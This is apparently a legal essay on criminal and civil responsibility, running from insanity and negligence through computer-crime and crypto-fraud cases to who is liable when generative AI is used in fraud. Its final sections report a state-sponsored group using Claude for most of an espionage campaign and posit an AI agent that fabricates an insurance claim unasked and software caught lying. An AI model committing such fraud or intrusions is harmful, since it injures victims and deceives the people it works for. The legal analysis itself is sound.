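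Both verdicts acquit the sleepwalker, so this muddle is not a disagreement about blame. The special verdict also lets a court manage any future risk he poses, which is a legal version of Strawson's objective attitude.

The basic insanity test, which dates from *M'Naghten's Case* of 1843, covers people who, because of a disease of the mind, did not know what they were doing or did not know that it was wrong. The Law Commission gives the example of a defendant who stabs a man in the delusion that he is the devil in disguise. Because she intended to kill, the prosecution may be able to prove the state of mind that murder requires, but she can still plead insanity. Infancy is a cruder exemption, since in England no child under ten can be guilty of any crime. A bright and spiteful nine-year-old may well satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but a fixed age means courts don't have to assess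 every child.

The driver with the sandwich chose to drive and to reach down, but wished nobody any harm. In England she is probably guilty of careless driving, which requires only that she drove worse than a competent and careful driver would, and she or her insurer will have to compensate the man. Under the Model Penal Code, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so a brief lapse might lead only to a claim for damages.

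Carelessness is difficult for theories of responsibility to explain, because careless people often do not notice the risk they are taking. Hart bases responsibility on capacity, so a driver distracted by a sandwich is responsible because she could have kept her eyes on the road and nothing prevented her. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, objects that neither Hart nor the philosopher Joseph Raz explains why negligence reflects badly enough on someone to justify blame or punishment, and proposes a further condition about the quality of the person's will. This works well for the distracted driver, who showed too little regard for the people at a bus stop by putting her sandwich ahead of their safety, even if she had nothing against them. It works less well for a conscientious driver whose attention wanders for a second.

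### Acts of God

"Act of God" is a legal defence that people and companies use, mainly against claims for compensation. The defendant argues that an extraordinary natural event caused the harm and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it or guarded against it.

In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), a landowner had dammed a stream to make ornamental lakes. Exceptionally heavy rain burst the banks, and the water carried away four bridges. The jury found that she had not been negligent and could not reasonably have anticipated such a flood, and the Court of Appeal held that she did not have to pay. In *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917), a town council had altered the course of a stream to build a children's paddling pool, and after extraordinary rain the water flooded railway property. The House of Lords still made the council pay. The Lords thought that anyone who interferes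 with a stream must leave the people downstream as safe as they were before.

The arguments in both cases were about what somebody had built and how much weather they should have allowed for, so neither court had to decide whether the rain was at fault. The defence may therefore apply less often as forecasting improves, because a flood that was unforeseeable in 1876 might now appear on a flood-risk map.

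### Pigs and railway engines

Some courts did try animals, and these trials are the most awkward evidence against this view. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy convicted a sow of killing a five-year-old boy and had her hanged by the hind legs. Her six piglets, found smeared with blood, were not convicted because there was not enough proof that they had taken part. Church courts also heard cases against rats, weevils and locusts. The lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée is said to have defended rats that failed to appear in court at Autun, arguing that the local cats made the journey too dangerous.

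Historians disagree about what these trials were for. They may have been a way to restore order after a horrifying death, to warn owners or to get rid of a dangerous animal ceremonially. The care taken over the piglets suggests that at least some participants took guilt seriously. If they sincerely believed that the sow was wicked, they were holding her accountable. But people can treat something as accountable when it isn't, as Xerxes did with the strait. A pig is a better candidate for accountability than a strait, because it responds to food and shouting and may learn to avoid what gets it beaten. Still, nobody has shown that a pig can recognise a child's life as a moral reason or understand a charge of murder. Only the people watching could have understood the rest of the trial, including the lawyers' arguments.

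Under a former rule of English law, a thing that caused a person's death, such as a cart, horse or millwheel, became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury valued it, and the owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train ran into a landslip in the cutting at Sonning, near Reading, killing passengers in its open trucks. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks.

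The demand for £1,000 went to the Great Western Railway, which owned the engine, even though a deodand looks like punishment of the object itself. Hart's criticism of Bentham applies here, because taking away an engine can influence its owner even though no threat can influence the engine. By the 1840s some juries were evidently using deodands to express anger at railway companies, although the law did not require any finding that a company was at fault. The bereaved also had no right to the money. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, and in the same year it gave the families of people killed by someone else's wrongful act or neglect a right to claim compensation. In practice, this replaced a payment attached to an object with one that depended on what a person or company had done.

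Traces of the old idea that objects can be held responsible survive in the United States, where the government can bring a forfeiture case that names property, such as a car or cash, as the defendant. The owner still has to argue the case and loses the property if the government wins.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability appears to be a limited exception to the conditions the philosophers describe. Hart's example is a statute against selling adulterated milk, under which a court can fine a dealer who took proper care and did not know the milk was adulterated. Hart says such offences are mostly petty and that lawyers have criticised them heavily. The Model Penal Code permits strict liability for minor offences it calls violations, which cannot lead to prison. For these it drops even the requirement of a voluntary act, unless the offence itself includes one.

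When an offence does not require fault, a court can fine a dealer for selling bad milk without asking what the dealer knew or should have noticed. The court must still establish who sold the milk, because a fine has a purpose only if it reaches someone who can pay it, test the next delivery or leave the trade. For the same reason, the zoo keeper has to pay for the harm done by an escaped bear. The dealer and the keeper need not be blameworthy, but both took on an activity that they could have run differently or given up. Strict liability can therefore still deter harm and compensate for it, even though it does not, at least in principle, condemn the defendant.

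Occasionally a court has gone further and convicted someone for a situation they did not control. In *R v Larsonneur* (1933), a Frenchwoman whose permission to stay in Britain had ended went to Ireland. The Irish authorities deported her, and police brought her back to Britain in custody. An English court then convicted her of being found in the country without permission, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction. The case is notorious and few lawyers defend it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that criminal law always requires a voluntary act. Under Australia's federal code, a state of affairs is voluntary only if the person was able to control it, which rules out such a conviction.

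### From an accident to an agent

An agent who created or ignored a danger can be responsible for an accident even if it had a natural cause. The man at the bus stop has no claim against the wind, but if the gust had torn a loose panel from the shelter and blown it into him, he could sue the company that maintained the shelter, provided it knew or should have known about the panel. At Sonning, rain had loosened the earth, but the railway had decided to carry passengers in open trucks between the engine and heavy goods wagons, which crushed them when the train stopped. Parliament soon afterwards required railways to protect their poorest passengers from the weather.

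Lawyers trace responsibility for involuntary movements back to earlier voluntary acts in much the same way. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court considered a driver who had an epileptic seizure, lost control of his car and killed four children. The prosecution alleged that he knew he was liable to seizures and had driven alone anyway. The court held that this could make him guilty of a crime, because setting out in the car was a voluntary act. English law has the same idea, which the Law Commission calls prior fault. It might apply to a sleepwalker who had barged into people before and still left his front door unlocked.

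How far responsibility for a natural disaster can be traced back to people depends on proof of what they knew and whether their actions made a difference. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with manslaughter. They accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and reassuring residents, some of whom stayed indoors that night when they would otherwise have slept outside. Much of the press wrongly reported that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake. A court convicted all seven in 2012. Two years later an appeal court cleared the scientists. It upheld the conviction of the official, who had said in a television interview that there was no danger, but reduced his sentence.

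## How does the law deal with a harmful act that nobody foresaw?

The Italian prosecutors who charged the L'Aquila scientists could rely on manslaughter, an old offence that covers careless killing. But someone who invents a new way to harm people may do something that no offence describes. A criminal court then has to acquit, even if the defendant intended the harm.

### No crime without a law

Under the principle of legality, or *nullum crimen sine lege* (Latin for "no crime without a law"), a court may convict people only of something that was already a crime when they did it. The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from making an act criminal, or raising the penalty for it, after it was committed. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar rule. The principle also requires lawmakers to define offences clearly and stops judges from stretching an offence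 to cover acts that merely resemble it.

Hart's idea of criminal law as a choosing system partly justifies the rule against punishing acts that were not crimes when they were committed, since people cannot decide whether to obey a law that does not exist yet. The rule also prevents officials from choosing whom to punish and finding a reason later. Germany's Nazi government removed that protection in 1935, when it let judges punish acts that no statute covered if they deserved punishment according to "healthy popular feeling".

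Courts in democracies have also stretched the definitions of offences. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students had sat down at a drugstore lunch counter in South Carolina and refused to leave. The state's trespass law covered entering after a warning to keep out, which the students had not received. The state's highest court read the law to cover refusing to leave as well. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

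Victims can suffer from the principle that people may be punished only for acts the law already forbids. The principle mainly exists for people who want to obey the law, but it also protects a man who knows he is doing wrong and picks his method because no statute mentions it. English judges once thought they could punish such people without a statute. After Parliament drove prostitutes off the streets in 1959, a publisher called Shaw sold a directory of their names and telephone numbers. In *Shaw v DPP* (1961), the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld his conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals, an offence that many lawyers doubted existed. In *Knuller v DPP* (1973), the Lords said they had no power to create new crimes. Denmark's criminal code takes a middle course by allowing punishment for an act that is entirely comparable to one a statute forbids.

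Civil courts have more freedom than criminal courts to apply a new rule to past conduct. When the House of Lords decided in 1932 that a woman could sue a manufacturer over a snail in her ginger beer, it applied a new general duty of care to a drink the company had already sold. Someone who finds a new way to cause harm may therefore have to pay damages even if they avoid prison.

### Two hackers and a love letter

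Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other customers' identification numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, a British Telecom information service that people reached by telephone from home computers. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), they altered stored data and ran up charges on other people's accounts, but mainly wanted to show off their skill.

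English law had no offence of entering a computer without permission, so prosecutors charged Gold and Schifreen with forgery. That offence requires a "false instrument", which the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 defined to include a disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". It was so unclear what the two had forged that the trial judge, after hearing all the prosecution evidence, had to ask the prosecutor what the instrument was. By the time the case reached the Lords, the prosecution's answer was the part of the Prestel computer that briefly held a customer's number and password while checking them.

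The jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions and the Lords agreed. Recording or storing something means keeping it for a while so that someone can retrieve it, and Prestel erased the password as soon as it had checked it. The Court of Appeal also saw an absurdity in the charge, because the machine supposedly deceived seemed to be the false instrument itself. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them. He said that getting into a databank by a trick was not a crime, and that only the legislature could make it one.

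Five days after the Lords' decision, an MP asked what the government would do. The minister replied that the Home Secretary was waiting for a report from the Law Commission, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. The University of Edinburgh's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* recounts that the Commission's report led to a bill from a backbench MP, Michael Colvin, which became the Act. The Act made unauthorised access an offence in itself, with heavier penalties for those who meant to commit a further crime, but it could not apply to Gold and Schifreen.

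The ILOVEYOU virus did far more damage, with estimates of up to $10 billion reported in CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. From 4 May 2000 it spread around the world as an email attachment disguised as a love letter, which sent copies of itself to the contacts of anyone who opened it. Internet providers traced the virus to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that stole passwords.

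Philippine investigators spent more than a month looking for a law under which to charge the Love Bug suspect. They settled on theft and a 1998 statute about "access devices", such as credit cards and account numbers. According to a justice department memorandum quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lack of law for Love Bug case*, the 1998 statute did not deal with hacking. The department dropped all the charges in August. The Philippines had enacted a law against hacking in June, but it was too late to apply to a virus released in May. The United States did have laws against hacking, but extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries.

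The missing offence was not the prosecutors' only problem. CBS News reports that the department also found too little evidence of theft. De Guzman had admitted only that he might have released the virus by accident, and police had found no computer in the apartment. (He told the journalist Geoff White in 2020 that he had written it.)

Some people did foresee the harm. *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reported that the bill that became the new statute had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. Gold and Schifreen were also far from the first hackers. In both cases, the law was missing mainly because legislators had not yet passed it.

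### Offences with broad wording

Lawmakers can leave fewer gaps by describing a kind of wrong without specifying the method. The US mail fraud statute of 1872 did this by punishing "any scheme or artifice to defraud" that used the post. In *Durland v. United States* (1896), the head of an investment company had sold bonds promising high returns, which prosecutors said he never meant to pay. He argued that fraud, like the older offence of false pretences, required a lie about an existing fact, not a promise about the future. The Supreme Court held that the statute also covered promises made in bad faith.

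Congress passed a wire fraud statute to match the mail fraud statute in 1952, and federal prosecutors now use both against schemes that their drafters could not have imagined. An offence broad enough to cover every new trick risks covering conduct that nobody had reason to think criminal, and the Supreme Court has responded by narrowing the offence several times. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), it held that the mail fraud statute protected only money and property. Congress responded by adding a provision on schemes to deprive others of "the intangible right of honest services", which prosecutors used against politicians and executives for many kinds of disloyal conduct.

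Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses, challenged the use of the federal honest-services fraud law against him. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited that law to bribes and kickbacks, which Skilling had not taken. Three justices would have gone further because they thought the law was too vague to convict anyone. A lower court still upheld his convictions, finding the evidence of other fraud overwhelming.

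*Kelly v. United States* (2020) concerned a clearer example of malevolent creativity. In September 2013, officials allied to the governor of New Jersey wanted to punish the mayor of Fort Lee for refusing to support the governor's re-election. They closed two of the three lanes reserved for the town's traffic at the George Washington Bridge, causing four days of gridlock, and told people it was a traffic study. The plan was new and effective, and they lied to carry it out, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out their federal fraud convictions because they had wanted to cause a traffic jam, not to obtain property.

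In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), however, the Court upheld the fraud conviction of a painting contractor that had won public contracts by pretending to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor argued that the state got the paintwork it paid for. The Court held that a person can commit fraud by using a serious lie to obtain money, even without wanting the victim to end up poorer.

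The central offence in England's Fraud Act 2006 is dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. The prosecution need not prove that anyone believed the representation. The Act also covers representations submitted to a machine. English courts had previously held that a person could not deceive a machine, and by 2006 that rule was becoming a problem.

### Old words and new machines

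Judges can also apply a word in an existing law to something its drafters had not considered. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), an employee erased the programs from a plastic card that controlled a computerised saw. An English court held that he had damaged the card, although it looked the same. This may have stretched the meaning of "damage" slightly, but the card no longer worked, and anyone who deliberately disables an employer's equipment can expect to face consequences.

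A more famous American case depended on the meaning of the word "intentionally". In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy. Operators could block the worm by making their computers falsely report that they did, so Morris programmed it to install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make these checks, and computers across the United States filled up with copies and stopped working.

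The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage or prevented others from using them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It noted that an earlier version of the statute had repeated its mental requirement before the words about damage, and that Congress dropped the repetition in 1986. The court also rejected his claim that he had merely gone beyond the access he was allowed, because he had used an email program and a directory program in ways unrelated to their purpose.

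Psychologists would call what Morris did negative creativity, because he did not intend the damage. The court sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. Congress has since rewritten the provision, which now grades the offence by whether the damage was intended, reckless or neither.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) shows why courts must limit how broadly they interpret a statute. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the same reading would criminalise anyone who broke an employer's rules by checking sports results on a work computer. Courts now have to apply the statute's wording on authorised access to AI agents as well.

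### New statutes

A new statute can describe the harm precisely and give everyone fair warning, but it usually comes too late for the first victims. It may also have gaps. Soon after the Computer Misuse Act came into force, a judge ruled that unauthorised access required using one computer to get into another. The defendant had used only his former employer's computer, to give himself a 70% discount, so he was acquitted. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1991)*, the Court of Appeal held that a single computer was enough.

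Lawmakers who react to one scandal may write an offence so narrow that the next inventive person avoids it, or so broad that it catches harmless people. Offences for AI-made images have raised the same difficulty. A statute works best when the harm is likely to recur in a recognisable form, as unauthorised access did. Prosecutors mostly have to rely on fraud law for tricks used only once.

### Two disputed crypto cases

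Working in crypto gave Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, no special protection from fraud law. An appeals court has upheld his conviction and 25-year sentence, as White reports in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Someone who deals only with software and takes money in a way the software permits is harder to convict.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto exchange that ran on automated code. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains that he traded with himself to inflate the value of the exchange's token, MNGO. He then borrowed other users' crypto against holdings tied to that value and, according to prosecutors, never intended to pay it back. He called this a successful and legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities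 fraud and market manipulation. The US Department of Justice described the case as its first over manipulation of an open crypto market.

In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Under *Durland*, a promise that someone never means to keep can be fraud, but the judge found no evidence that Eisenberg had promised anything. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing proved at trial showed that using its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. Eisenberg also had not lied about his collateral, because the software measured its market value itself. The judge set aside the other convictions because prosecutors had not shown enough of a connection with New York to hold the trial there.

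The ruling does not go as far as the slogan "code is law", the idea that anything the software allows is permissible. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Eisenberg's alleged manipulation also involved trades on other platforms. The judge did not consider what Mango's code permitted relevant to those trades.

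Prosecutors have appealed on the wire fraud charge. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that, according to Mango's user guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans. The user guide seems their best point, since it is evidence of what Mango told its users. The appeal appears to be undecided as of December 2026.

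The case against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, involved a more elaborate trick. Computers called validators add transactions to Ethereum, a public crypto ledger, in batches called blocks. Traders can make a lot of money from the order of trades within a block. A "sandwich" bot, for example, looks for someone about to buy a token, buys it first, and sells once the other person's purchase has raised the price. Fortune (2024) described profiting from the order of trades as distasteful to many people in crypto but not illegal.

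In April 2023 the brothers set a trap for these bots. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes it from the court's opinion:

1. The brothers submitted eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged their own trades around them in a block.
2. A go-between called a relay was supposed to keep the block's contents secret until a validator had committed to it by signing a summary, known as a header.
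3. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents anyway.
4. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own. According to prosecutors, they drained about $25 million in 12 seconds.

Their first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. DL News reported a dispute in court over mens rea, after prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know they were breaking the law. Ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse, but fraud still requires an intention to deceive. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, proposed a brief supporting acquittal. DL News also reported that James's lawyer compared his client to Eisenberg.

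On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. A lie counts as wire fraud only if it is material, meaning roughly that it could influence the recipient's decision. She found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. The bear-suit video was different, even though the insurer saw through it, because a claims handler looks at a video before deciding whether to pay. On the bait, The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentations and were not on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

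Toon's (2026) report on the acquittal used the slogan *Code is Law* in its headline, but Judge Clarke did not go that far. She said the question was not whether the brothers had behaved morally, or even whether they had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. An English court might have reached a different result. The Fraud Act covers false representations to machines and does not require them to have an effect, so prosecutors could have avoided the problem that ended the New York case. They would still have had to prove that the zeros were a false representation and that the brothers were dishonest.

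The brothers' case is over, but Eisenberg's may not be, because the US Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence. If the government wins its appeal against Eisenberg, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. The brothers' jury never reached a verdict, so reversing their acquittal would require a second trial.

### When an idea becomes a crime

There are practical as well as moral reasons not to punish people merely for thinking of a harmful plan. In the revenge studies, most people who had just invented something nasty said they would not do it, and a law against such ideas would punish many people who were never going to act.

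Courts have to decide where preparation ends and an attempt begins. In England an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Gullefer* (1990), the defendant had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He climbed onto the track and waved his arms at the dogs, hoping that the stewards would declare the race void so that he could reclaim his stake. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet gone to the bookmaker to ask for the money. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must have taken a "substantial step" that strongly supports a criminal purpose. Gullefer might well have lost under that test, because his conduct on the track had few plausible innocent explanations.

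A person can be guilty of an attempt even if the plan could not have succeeded. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man who thought he was dealing with illegal drugs was guilty of an attempt, although the packages contained a harmless substance like snuff. However, the Model Penal Code allows a court to reduce or dismiss the charge when a scheme is so unlikely to succeed that neither the scheme nor the person behind it is dangerous.

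Planning with other people makes a person liable sooner. In English law, an agreement to commit a crime is enough for conspiracy. California also requires one of the conspirators to do something towards the crime, such as buying a bear costume. Federal wire fraud can also be complete early, because the offence is using a wire communication to carry out a fraudulent scheme, whether or not the scheme succeeds.

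Parliament has gone further for some kinds of harm by making preparation an offence. The Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so. In England, the Fraud Act makes it an offence to possess an article if the person intends it to be used for fraud. The Act expressly includes computer programs. A case depends more on proof of intent when the person has done little to carry out the harm.

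### Does ingenuity raise the sentence?

US federal judges consult guidelines that rate the seriousness of an offence with a number, called the offence level, and convert that number into a range of months in prison. Judges must consider the range but need not follow it. Two provisions in the 2025 edition come close to penalising ingenuity.

The fraud guideline adds two levels if the offence involved "sophisticated means" and the defendant intentionally engaged in or caused the conduct that made it sophisticated. The commentary defines sophisticated means as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding the offence, such as concealing money in shell companies. A separate provision adds two levels if the defendant used a special skill that significantly helped to commit or conceal the crime. A special skill is one that members of the public do not have and that usually takes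 substantial education, training or a licence, such as an accountant's or a chemist's.

Suppose an accountant with no criminal record runs a fraud that a court puts at level 20, mostly because of the amount lost. Leaving aside any reductions, the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Offence level | Advisory range |
|---|---|---|
| Before either addition | 20 | 33–41 months |
| Sophisticated means, add 2 | 22 | 41–51 months |
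| Special skill, add 2 | 24 | 51–63 months |

Together, the additions raise the bottom of the range by a year and a half. The accountant's lawyer would probably argue that they punish the same thing twice, because the guidelines do not allow the special-skill addition if the offence level already takes the skill into account.

A person can have a special skill without formal training. In *United States v. Petersen* (1996), an appeals court applied the special-skill provision to a hacker with extraordinary computer skills. In *United States v. Lee* (2002), the same court refused to apply it to a man who had copied the Honolulu Marathon's website to sell fake entry packages, because his skills were much more ordinary.

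English judges make a similar assessment with less calculation. The Sentencing Council's 2014 fraud guideline treats sophistication or significant planning as a sign of high culpability. For a fraud of about £1 million, the starting point is seven years in prison for high culpability, compared with five for medium.

None of these rules depends on whether the method was new. A complicated network of shell companies can bring the two-level increase for sophisticated means, even though shell companies are an old trick. A federal judge would probably not find a bear costume especially complex, though it is much more original.

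## Who is responsible when a person uses generative AI to commit fraud or an attack?

A person who deliberately uses generative AI to defraud or attack someone is guilty of the same crime as a person who does it without AI. Responsibility is harder to establish when the person leaves more of the work to the software. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant intended or knew, and people who delegate a task may know very little about how the software carries it out.

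In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) divides the harms by whether a person acted with criminal intent. She calls a person's interaction with the software malicious if its purpose is to cause harm, and dangerous if it is lawful but may accidentally cause serious harm. The same fraud can be malicious on the user's part and merely dangerous on the part of the company that supplied the software.

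### AI as a tool

David Sanchez of Florida pretended to be N3ON, a popular online streamer, to cheat the organisers of a new cryptocurrency. According to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), he set up accounts that seemed to belong to the streamer and made agreements in his name. He also sent the organisers an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice confirming that he would take part. They transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to accounts that Sanchez controlled. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and was sentenced to 47 months in prison.

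Neither offence depends on the use of AI, and a talented mimic could have made the recording. Sanchez knew that the streamer had not agreed to anything, and he wanted the organisers to believe otherwise so that they would pay. Panattoni considers such cases less challenging than unintended harms, because the person who uses the software to commit the crime is directly responsible. AI leaves the analysis of a user's liability "essentially unchanged", according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers.

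AI can also make a new kind of fraud practical. Michael Smith of North Carolina collected royalties by having thousands of fake accounts play songs on streaming services. The services would have noticed an enormous number of plays for one song, so he used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs (The Washington Times, 2026). He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8 million. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. Existing fraud law already covered his crime, which was pretending that people were listening.

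Sanchez received a much longer sentence than Smith, although he took far less money. This is partly because aggravated identity theft normally carries two years in prison on top of any other sentence. Both men used AI, so it does not explain the difference.

### When the software devises the method

Suppose a car owner asks an AI agent for a way to cheat his insurer. The agent comes up with a story about a bear, generates a video and files the claim. The owner did not invent the method and may never have watched the video, but he intended to get money by deceiving the insurer, and fraud does not require him to have chosen the particular lie.

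Courts have convicted accomplices who knew little about the method of an attack. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), Maxwell had driven ahead of a carload of terrorists to show them the way to a pub, and one of them threw a bomb into it. He said he had not known what kind of attack they planned. The House of Lords upheld his convictions because he had known that they would commit one of several violent crimes. A person who orders an attack and leaves the details to software has less of an excuse than Maxwell, who was only helping.

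The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, but it suits attacks carried out with AI surprisingly well. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not be targeting a particular computer, program or data. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's network could therefore be guilty even if they take no interest in how it does so.

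Some intruders already leave most of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, detected in mid-September 2025. The company attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) reports that AI did 80–90% of the work and a human operator stepped in only for critical decisions.

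Those percentages, which come from Anthropic, measure how much labour the group saved, not how much of the blame belongs to the people involved. A burglar who uses a machine for nine-tenths of the drilling is still guilty of the whole burglary. The people who chose the targets and took the critical decisions would be the principal offenders, if a court could ever try them. Other criminals have tried similar things since, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including intrusions and scams.

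Planning a crime with AI may make it harder to convict someone before he attempts it. A man who works out a fraud alone with a chatbot is probably not guilty of conspiracy, which requires an agreement with another person. In England, though, he might be guilty of possessing an article for use in fraud if he has a scam script saved on his laptop.

The user could also argue for a lighter sentence. If he asked for a fraud and got an elaborate network of shell companies, he could say that he never intended anything so complicated and that the US sentencing guideline on sophisticated means should not apply. He may also have no special skill if all the expertise came from the software.

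In 2024, by contrast, the Utah Legislature allowed judges to treat the knowing use of AI as an aggravating factor if it materially assisted in planning, committing or concealing a crime. Panattoni likewise suggests that using AI might justify a more severe penalty where it increases a crime's impact. A harsher sentence makes sense if the software helped a fraudster reach 10,000 victims instead of ten, but less so if a chatbot wrote one letter that he could have copied from a book.

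### Is the software an innocent agent?

A relative who unknowingly files a false insurance claim is an innocent agent, and so was a child in *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium medicine, and told her to give the baby a dose. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal amount. The mother was guilty of murder, even though neither the nurse nor her child knew the laudanum was meant to kill and the baby did not die in the way the mother had planned.

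The doctrine concerns the conduct of people, so it does not apply to an AI agent as it does to the five-year-old. The Model Penal Code holds a defendant accountable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act, and software is not a person under the code.

This rarely helps the user, because courts do not need the doctrine when the intermediary is a machine. In *DPP v K* (1990), a schoolboy put acid in a hot-air hand dryer in the school toilets, and the next boy to use it was scarred. The High Court held that this could be an assault, although the first boy had left the room and the dryer delivered the acid. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" if it would be a crime for that person to do it directly. The statute does not specify who or what must perform the act.

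An AI agent is less predictable than a simple machine, so a defence lawyer might argue that its choice of method breaks the causal link between the user and the harm. English law accepts this argument when the choice is a person's. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man who had supplied a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter, because the adult who died had freely chosen to inject it. A court that regarded an AI agent's choices as equally free would therefore help guilty users avoid liability. As long as courts treat the software as a tool, the user remains responsible for what he set out to do with it.

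Under a Utah statute, the Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI, or if they "intentionally prompt[] or otherwise cause[]" generative AI to commit it. StateScoop reported the change in *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes*, but the loophole was probably small, since a court could already have treated the software as a tool.

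The wording also raises a problem with offences that require mens rea, because software cannot literally commit one unless it has a state of mind. A court would presumably have to ask whether the act would be an offence if a person did it. The scope of "intentionally" is also unclear, as it was in the case of Robert Morris's worm. If the word covers only typing the prompt, someone who deliberately typed an innocent request could be guilty of whatever followed. A court would probably reject that reading and require the state of mind needed for the underlying offence.

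### Money "by any means"

Now suppose the car owner does not mention the insurer. He tells an AI agent that he needs $50,000 by Friday, by any means, and the agent files the false claim about the bear while he is asleep.

To prove intention, prosecutors would have to show that he wanted the software to cheat someone, or knew it was practically certain to. The phrase "by any means" does not prove this by itself, because most managers who tell sales staff to do whatever it takes do not want them to commit crimes.

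American courts sometimes accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An owner who adds "and don't tell me how" to his instructions may meet this test if he also thinks the software will probably cheat, but simply falling asleep while it runs is not enough.

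He would be reckless if he realised that there was a substantial risk of cheating and went ahead without a good reason. His previous experience with the software would be important evidence. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), which Just Security discusses, two large dogs killed their owner's neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before, and the owner had ignored repeated warnings. The California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew that she was endangering someone's life. Her guilt did not depend on the dogs being guilty of anything. Just Security draws a lesson from the case for AI developers, but it applies at least as well to a user who has caught the software lying before and gives it another open-ended task.

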